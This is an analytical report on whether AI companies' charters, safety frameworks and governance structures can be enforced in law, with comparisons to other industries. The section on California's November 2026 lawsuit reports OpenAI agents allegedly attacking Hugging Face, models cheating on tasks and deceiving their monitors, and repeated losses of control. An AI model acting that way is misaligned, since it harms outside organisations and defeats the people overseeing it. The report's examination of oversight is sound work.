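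Three smaller developers also lack an outside guardian. Mistral, a French company that sells AI to businesses and governments, signed the Seoul commitments but has an ordinary commercial structure. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund he founded. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, promised at its launch to build nothing but safe superintelligence and said its business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure. The promise depends on its founders and investors, who can change the business model.

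### The four tests

The table applies the tests of trigger, amendment, visibility and enforcement to the main texts.

| Text | Definite trigger | Who can change it | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | Fairly definite on weapons, less so on surveillance | Google | Partly; classified work is secret | Nobody with a clear right |
| Google's AI Principles, 2025 | No | Google | Hardly, since Google does the weighing | Nobody with a clear right |
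| DeepMind's agreement with Google | Creation of AGI | Presumably the two parties | No; neither party published it | The two parties, under one owner since 2014 |
| xAI's benefit status, 2023–24 | No | Stockholders | Only through the yearly report | Stockholders and directors |
| Safety frameworks of all three | Partly; each company sets its own thresholds | The company | Partly | California's attorney general, since 2026 |

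Only the safety frameworks have an enforcer outside the company and its owners, and California's statute covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks too.

### Does a special structure change what companies do?

In 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies with very different structures to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, including classified work. Anthropic refused in February because it wanted contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI and xAI accepted. Google signed on 27 April, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

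The two companies with mission-based structures therefore made opposite choices, and OpenAI ended up alongside two companies that have no such structure. However, The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that OpenAI said it kept full control of its technical safeguards, whereas Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said that ignoring the words "should not" would not breach the contract.

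The founders' views seem a better explanation for Anthropic's refusal than its trust, which did not yet have its majority on the board. Those views may also explain why Anthropic has a trust at all, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the people who chose it. The same problem affects safety indices, in which Anthropic and OpenAI scored above Meta and xAI in 2025, with Google DeepMind in between.

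Google's handling of military contracts changed between 2018 and 2026, although its structure and controlling founders stayed the same. In 2018 it gave up Project Maven after the protests and, Turner writes, dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract because of the new principles. In 2026 it signed the Pentagon deal the same day more than 600 employees asked it not to. By then Google had deleted the pledge, its rivals had accepted the terms, and the government had shown that it would punish a refusal. Turner had warned senior colleagues that Google's many government contracts and its antitrust cases made it likely to give in.

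xAI's formal status tells readers even less about its conduct. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, the same month in which its benefit status had already lapsed, and published its first safety framework the following year.

Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but so far their owners, customers and products explain their conduct at least as well as their charters and structures do. The structures more clearly affect who could overrule management. The OpenAI Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's directors over a military contract or an unsafe model, even if it never has. At Meta, only Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors.

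## Who can enforce these documents in law?

A founder with most of the votes can win any stockholder election but can't use those votes to stop a lawsuit. A lawsuit's success depends on who has standing, what they must prove and what a court can order. Nobody can sue merely because a company has departed from its charter. A plaintiff must bring a claim under an existing branch of law, such as corporate, charity, consumer or securities law, and most of these protect people's money rather than the company's mission.

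### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance profit against the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* doesn't set how much weight each should get. It also gives the public no claim, because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

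Stockholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue over how its board balances profit against other interests only if they together hold at least 2% of all the shares. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. A 2% stake would therefore be worth about $17 billion, so hardly anyone could sue except the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors.

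In a listed PBC, the plaintiffs must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, so $2 million worth was about 24,100 shares. Two per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $30 billion, so listing made it far cheaper to qualify. A rich individual or a well-funded advocacy group could now buy enough stock to sue. The plaintiffs' shares must be worth $2 million on the day they file, so if the price halved, they would need about 48,200 shares.

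Ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum shareholding for suits, as Open Casebook points out. One share is therefore enough to sue on Alphabet's behalf, if other conditions are met, but not to sue over the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors. Alphabet's directors don't have a balancing duty.

Proving a breach is much harder than buying the shares. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This closely resembles the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts have long declined to second-guess honest business decisions. Judges reason that directors know the business better than judges do, and would become too cautious if they could be sued whenever a risk turned out badly. Courts have a further reason to defer to the directors of a PBC, because there is no agreed way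 to decide how much revenue a company should give up for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report that a new model might help with serious cyberattacks, listen to staff who oppose its release, and release it anyway because they think a safety-minded company should stay in the lead. A stockholder who sued would almost certainly lose. The stockholder would have a stronger case if the directors had never asked for the report, or if one of them had a large private stake in a customer waiting for the model. Owning Anthropic shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest.

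A stockholder who won could ask the court to block the decision or make the board reconsider it. Damages are less likely, because the company can shield its directors from paying them for a failure to balance interests. It can do so because such a failure counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty, unless a director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise.

Stockholders may also struggle to find evidence. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give them a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its progress under those standards, and its own assessment of that progress. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

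OpenAI Group's mission-only rule for safety decisions would be easier to enforce, because minutes showing that the directors discussed lost revenue would be good evidence of a breach. But most stockholders invested for that revenue and have little reason to complain. The Foundation does have a reason, but it can replace the directors without going to court.

### Attorneys general and charitable assets

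OpenAI's nonprofit has a stronger potential enforcer in California's attorney general. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that the state treats nonprofits as charities, whose resources must serve the public interest, and makes the attorney general responsible for protecting them. The attorney general can sue without owning shares or suffering any loss, but would have to show that directors had diverted charitable assets or otherwise breached their duties to the charity. A court could then block a transaction, order the return of money or remove directors.

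This power gives an attorney general the most leverage before a transaction closes. Bonta and Jennings could complicate or possibly halt OpenAI's planned restructuring, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). As Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* recounts, they reminded OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission. They later obtained the conditions of October 2025. If OpenAI broke one of these, Bonta would have to prove only the breach, not that a disputed decision had betrayed the mission.

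Outsiders can ask an attorney general to act but can't force one to. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit his deal with OpenAI. It argued that evidence from Musk's trial showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission for profit, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

The coalition has also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing. According to ArcaMax, it claims that Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever held shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that does business with OpenAI. Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code restricts deals in which a nonprofit's director has a material financial interest, and a court can make the director hand over the profits. But such a deal can be lawful if the other directors knew the facts and approved it on fair terms. OpenAI could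 also argue that the section covers only nonprofits formed in California, and that its own was formed in Delaware.

Charity law is of little use against Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which hold no comparable charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He helped found the nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in state court in February 2024, then moved to federal court in August. He argued that he had given the money for charitable purposes, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a commercial business after promising to keep it a nonprofit. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

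Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He had to show that his gifts came with a binding obligation to use them for a particular purpose and that OpenAI had broken that obligation. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which required him to show that the defendants had kept benefits that in fairness they ought to give up.

OpenAI (2025) argued in a motion to avoid a trial that Musk lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Standing is a serious obstacle for any donor, because someone who gives money to a charity outright normally keeps no legal right to supervise how the charity spends it. The attorney general does that instead. Musk's case nevertheless went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

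Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He also sought $150 billion according to CBS News, or up to $134 billion according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure, provided he kept control. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company. One of them, John Coates of Harvard, said it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

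The nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and took less than two hours to reach a unanimous finding on 18 May 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the threshold question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment so, counting back from August 2024, Musk could not rely on harm from before August 2021 for the first claim or before August 2022 for the second. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives November 2021 as the cut-off for a third count, presumably the one against Microsoft.

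Musk testified that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so closely involved in its early work should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed that he had sued too late.

The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. The Decoder quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

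The finding was about dates. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unlawfully. The finding therefore doesn't support what either side has said since. Musk still says that they stole a charity, and OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

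Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the judges will consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, he would probably get another chance to argue his case rather than Altman's removal.

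The time limit is especially hard on donors to an organisation that changes gradually. Musk might have struggled to show any harm in 2019, when OpenAI could say that its new subsidiary capped investors' profits and answered to the nonprofit, but by 2024 he was too late to sue. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so Bonta could still have acted on events that were too old for Musk. Bonta chose to negotiate instead and agreed not to object to the restructuring, which would make it harder for him to challenge it now.

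### When a promise becomes deception

A company can also break the law by misleading people about its conduct, even if nobody could have enforced the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. It doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive. State laws are similar, and they can apply to a blog post or safety framework as well as an advertisement.

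Courts make an exception for puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. When Bonta and Jennings criticised OpenAI in September 2025 over deaths linked to ChatGPT, Taylor replied, "Safety is our highest priority". A prosecutor would struggle to prove this false, because outsiders have no agreed way to measure a company's priorities. But if a company says that it tests every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, releasing one model without that test makes the statement false.

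Promises about the future are harder to classify as deceptive. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, but a company has if it never intended to keep the promise or continues to advertise it after breaking it. Google openly withdrew its pledge on weapons in 2025, which makes a deception claim difficult. The claim would have been much stronger if Google had secretly signed a weapons contract while the pledge was still on its website.

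A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has since subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. This combination suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what happened. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

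If the FTC finds deception, it usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct for a first offence, and it can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook, for example, settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The FTC can therefore make a voluntary statement binding, but only after the company has misled people.

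### California's lawsuit of November 2026

California Attorney General Rob Bonta went further than the FTC on 16 November 2026, when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computer systems. In the most serious incident, in July, about 700 agents allegedly took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over these attacks.

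Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that OpenAI in fact developed models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive those monitoring them. He also claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. To prove this, he must show that the conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people, and he argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

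OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may help OpenAI show that it has been candid since July, but they don't answer the allegation that earlier statements were misleading. Bonta still has to connect particular statements with facts that made them false. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

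He is asking for an order that OpenAI make its testing safe, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts can instead count misleading communications as violations, which multiplies the total. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants.

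The order on testing would probably change OpenAI's conduct more than either sum. Penalties also create a problem, because anything the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting.

Other states have used similar laws to challenge ChatGPT's effects on users. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices act and common law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint, filed on 1 June, names Altman personally, includes fraudulent misrepresentation among its ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. A bipartisan group of eight states filed their own suits in October.

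People who say they were harmed by a chatbot can sue for negligence without proving that any promise was false. Reuters counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In cases like these, plaintiffs could use a company's published safety policy as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, but a breach of the policy would not by itself prove negligence.

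### Securities fraud

Investors have a stronger claim than consumers if a false statement is in a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, they must show that the registration statement was materially false or misleading, but not that anyone intended to mislead them. They can recover up to the fall in the shares' value from the offer price, less any part that the company can show had another cause. An investor who bought 1,000 Anthropic shares at an offer price of $83 could recover up to $23,000 if the shares fell to $60.

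A company's statements in places such as blog posts and interviews usually come under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Private investors who sue under the rule have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss.

Puffery is also a defence to investors' fraud claims. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded investors by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then violated. The judges considered such a code inherently aspirational. OpenAI's Charter and most mission statements are much closer to that code than to a factual description of the business. The more precise statements in a safety framework or prospectus carry more legal risk, which gives lawyers a reason to make them vaguer.

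Investors may have no claim even when a company clearly lies about safety. If Anthropic secretly skipped a promised test and released a model sooner, and its share price rose, its investors would have lost nothing. And when investors do win, none of the money goes to the people the model endangered.

### Laws that make a safety framework binding

California's SB 53 deals with broken safety promises more directly. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties cover those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. The state therefore has to prove only that a developer didn't follow its own framework, not that anyone was misled or lost money.

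The framework must cover a list of subjects, including:

- how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what it does to reduce such risks, and how it checks that this is enough before release;
- how outside experts take part;
- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it manages risks from using its own models internally.

The law doesn't set the thresholds, however, so a company can reduce its risk of a breach by promising less. It can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main offence is therefore breaking a promise that is still on the company's website.

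Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Enforcement also requires people who can recognise a breach. Attorney General Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). SB 53 also helps by protecting certain employees who report problems, since they are the most likely to know when a company has skipped a step.

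An early dispute over SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI said it had complied because those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not take the argument to court, although Bonta could. The two claims in his November lawsuit, however, are unfair competition and public nuisance.

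Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach third parties' systems. The change would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face and would put the same duty on OpenAI's rivals.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's SB 53 in most respects but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than 15 days. Penalties under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

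The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

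Fines can be far larger in Europe. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which serves the purpose of a safety framework more closely than a fine after the fact.

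### The White House accord

The accord that technology leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no such enforcement, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty under it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the commitments voluntary, and when a reporter asked President Trump whether the agreement was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, ABC News reports.

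The FTC's investigation became public the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Consumer protection law could give the accord some legal force. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls and no auditor had, the FTC could treat that as deception. It has brought such cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for protecting Europeans' personal data. A company could avoid this risk by not saying whether it follows the accord.

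## What does evidence from other industries show?

Courts can enforce little of what AI companies say about their purpose, so most of these statements matter only if they influence conduct in some other way. AI companies are too few and too young to show whether that happens. But researchers have tested purpose statements and ethics codes elsewhere, and some companies in other industries have had mission-based structures for decades.

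### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

On 19 August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The Business Roundtable, which published the statement, had maintained since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders. The signatories now promised to deliver value to all their stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities. Like OpenAI's Charter, the statement was public and broad, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it.

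Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, checked whether the signatories had changed their own rules to match. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 listed American companies that had signed and examined the two years that followed. Very little had changed:

- Of the 105 companies that updated their corporate governance guidelines, which tell directors whom they serve, only nine changed the wording on corporate purpose. Another 57 kept an explicit commitment to shareholders first.
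- Shareholders asked 26 companies to explain or carry out the statement through formal proposals. All 26 opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing required no changes.
- Only one company's bylaws mentioned stakeholders in any relevant way.
- Most of the guidelines required directors to own stock or be paid in it, and none tied their pay to the treatment of stakeholders.

Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

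This is good evidence that the companies gave the statement no formal weight, but weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company can treat its workers better without editing its guidelines. The Business Roundtable's own explanation is that the best chief executives had long run their companies this way and signed partly to challenge themselves to do more. If so, the signatories should have had better records than similar companies before they signed, or improved afterwards.

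Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, tested both possibilities. They compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to match the signatories on size, profitability, growth, debt and similar features. They counted penalties for breaking federal rules in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the signing.

Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than their peers to have at least one violation in a given year. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. Signatories' carbon emissions were no lower than their peers', and they spent more on lobbying. None of these gaps narrowed after 2019.

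The finding that signatories failed to improve relative to their peers is more informative than the finding that they had more violations. They may have had more violations partly because they run more factories and warehouses, which give inspectors more to find, although the result held when the researchers matched companies on assets or number of employees instead of market value. Such differences change little from year to year, so they can't easily explain the lack of improvement. The main weakness is the short period, which included the pandemic. Adding data for 2017 and 2021 did not change the result, but a company might need longer than two years to change how it treats people.

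The best evidence on the other side comes from Dammann and Lawrence's *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (2024). They argue that signing the statement shows investors what kind of person runs a company, and that critics who complain that nobody can enforce it misunderstand this. Sincere chief executives have more reason to sign, they reason, because insincere ones are more likely to act against the statement later and risk public shaming. They found that signatories had higher scores for environmental and social performance in 2019, and that signing predicted further improvement on employees and communities. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

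Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored signatories higher. They attribute this to the ratings, which in their earlier research tracked how much a company disclosed and had no correlation with its violations or emissions. The remaining evidence is the withdrawals from Russia, which were real and costly actions. But the effect was small, and companies had other reasons to leave, such as sanctions and pressure from customers.

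On balance, the studies suggest that a broad statement of purpose changes a company's conduct little, if at all. This finding applies most directly to Meta's and xAI's mission statements. Unlike almost all of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have written their missions into documents that bind their directors. Most of their more specific promises, including the stop-and-assist clause, are not in those documents.

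Founder control makes the comparison harder. If a statement is mainly a signal about the person in charge, it should be more informative at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can stay as long as he likes, than at one where the next chief executive may have different views. But the signal is credible only if breaking the promise has serious consequences, and Meta's stockholders can't remove Zuckerberg for it. Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that, without an enforceable mechanism, the best remaining option is pressure from customers, such as the boycotts of Nike over child labour. Nike's customers could boycott it because they learned what had happened in its factories, but an AI company's customers rarely learn what happened in its safety tests.

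### Do ethics codes change individual decisions?

A charter might still affect the engineers who build a product, even if it has no effect on the board. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as a lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code.

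Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations based on real dilemmas. In one, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive to keep working. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would do this, as did six of the 56 who had not. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

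The result is easy to overstate, because with about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group was also told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only the added effect of the code's text. It also measured only what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions with a code, and two that found no significant effect.

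The researchers also tested whether knowing about a real scandal affected people's choices. One situation resembled the Volkswagen case, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the case was willing to write the software, but some of the other students were. The students who followed the news may already have been more careful. If the effect is real, though, a detailed account of an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face may guide an AI developer better than a page of principles.

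Unlike these participants, AI researchers have scarce skills, and many could find another job within days, so they can act together when they think their employer has broken a promise. A questionnaire that people answer alone can't measure this. Even if a charter didn't change anyone's private decisions, several hundred employees could still quote the same sentence from it in a petition.

### Benefit corporations and foundation owners

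The evidence on benefit corporations is discouraging, even though legal structures should be more durable than statements. Most American states that offer this form require a yearly report on the company's public benefit. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) checked about 100 early benefit corporations and found that fewer than a tenth had complied. Most were small businesses that few people were watching, and they faced little or no penalty for not reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI are far more likely to file their reports, because they have legal departments and OpenAI has promised California a yearly one. For these two companies, Murray's result suggests that a reporting duty does little unless somebody checks.

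Foundation ownership has a much better record. In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared such companies with others in Denmark. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less, and survived longer. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful, which may explain part of the difference in survival. It is less likely to explain the stable ownership, since a Danish foundation usually can't sell its controlling stake easily.

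These foundations do use their power. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI Group, but it has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed over how quickly to change the board's membership, and the chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave. The foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. But the dispute was about commercial performance, after Novo Nordisk had lost market share in obesity drugs in the United States.

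Fried and Reiter consider this the crucial difference. The foundations behind Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey have missions that align with investors' interests, because the foundations need the company's profits to fund their charitable work. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have mission-minded owners, but no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission. So the Danish research shows that a foundation can keep control for generations, but offers little evidence on whether it would give up profit for safety.

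*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that foundation-owned Danish companies performed better financially when their foundations kept more distance from them, for example by having separate boards. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Good financial results aren't the Foundation's purpose, but a board too close to a company to judge its business well is unlikely to judge its safety well either. In 2002, Hershey's trust tried to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, a judge halted the sale, and the trust dropped the plan. The OpenAI Foundation could likewise vote to give up its special shares, and the Hershey case suggests that an attorney general with early notice might stop it.

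### What Ben & Jerry's board could do

Fried and Reiter know of only one company besides OpenAI and Anthropic where self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors whose interests clearly conflicted with it. That company is Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. It had lost almost half its stock market value by 1999, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it and became its only stockholder. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board for Ben & Jerry's.

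Nine of the eleven seats belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Only a majority of these directors could ask for one of them to be removed. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably thought inconsistent with it. They also allocated the company's charitable donations.

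Unilever controlled everything else. It appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations and supervised the staff. The mission could evolve only in ways consistent with the company's historical mission, which the articles of incorporation described as "nonpartisan".

For twenty years the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open. The directors sometimes considered suing but did not.

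### The Israeli licence and the end of the arrangement

In May 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. In July the company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not approved that sentence. Because they did not control the company's website, they sent their objection to NBC.

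At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever's stock quickly lost almost $10 billion in value. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results around the same time, so the board's decision can't account for the whole loss. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, but he had other problems, including a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

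Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the occupied territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end these sales, and their attempt helped make them permanent. They sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and later to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds for at least ten years. It then rejected the groups she chose. An arbitrator found its first rejection reasonable, and the board sued again in November 2024.

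Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which began trading in December 2025. Gioino reports that Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders of Ben & Jerry's, had already quit in protest. A week after the listing, Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits for the board and removed Mittal, who had said she did not plan to resign. This is hard to reconcile with the protection the independent directors received in 2000. Most of the independent directors have since left, and one lawsuit was still open in May 2026.

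### How far the case applies to AI

Fried and Reiter call the experiment a spectacular failure because, they argue, the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Their verdict is fair with regard to the Israeli licence but too harsh on the arrangement as a whole, which lasted two decades and, if the board's account is right, saved a factory. *Social Mission Impossible (2024)* instead blames the parent company. It argues that a purpose-driven subsidiary needs legal protection from a sole owner with different motives, and treats Ben & Jerry's as an example of what happens without that protection.

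In both accounts, the board could make an announcement, but Unilever, which owned the assets and employed the people, could undo it. Guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic hold stronger formal powers because they choose most or all of the directors, so they would not have to rely on objecting in public.

AI guardians lack any hold over the staff. Unilever never had to worry that its ice cream makers would all leave for a competitor and take the recipe for the next product with them. OpenAI's employees made a similar threat in 2023, which was enough to defeat a board with full legal authority. At Anthropic, the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust by voting. The way around the guardians differs by company, but a determined opponent found one at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

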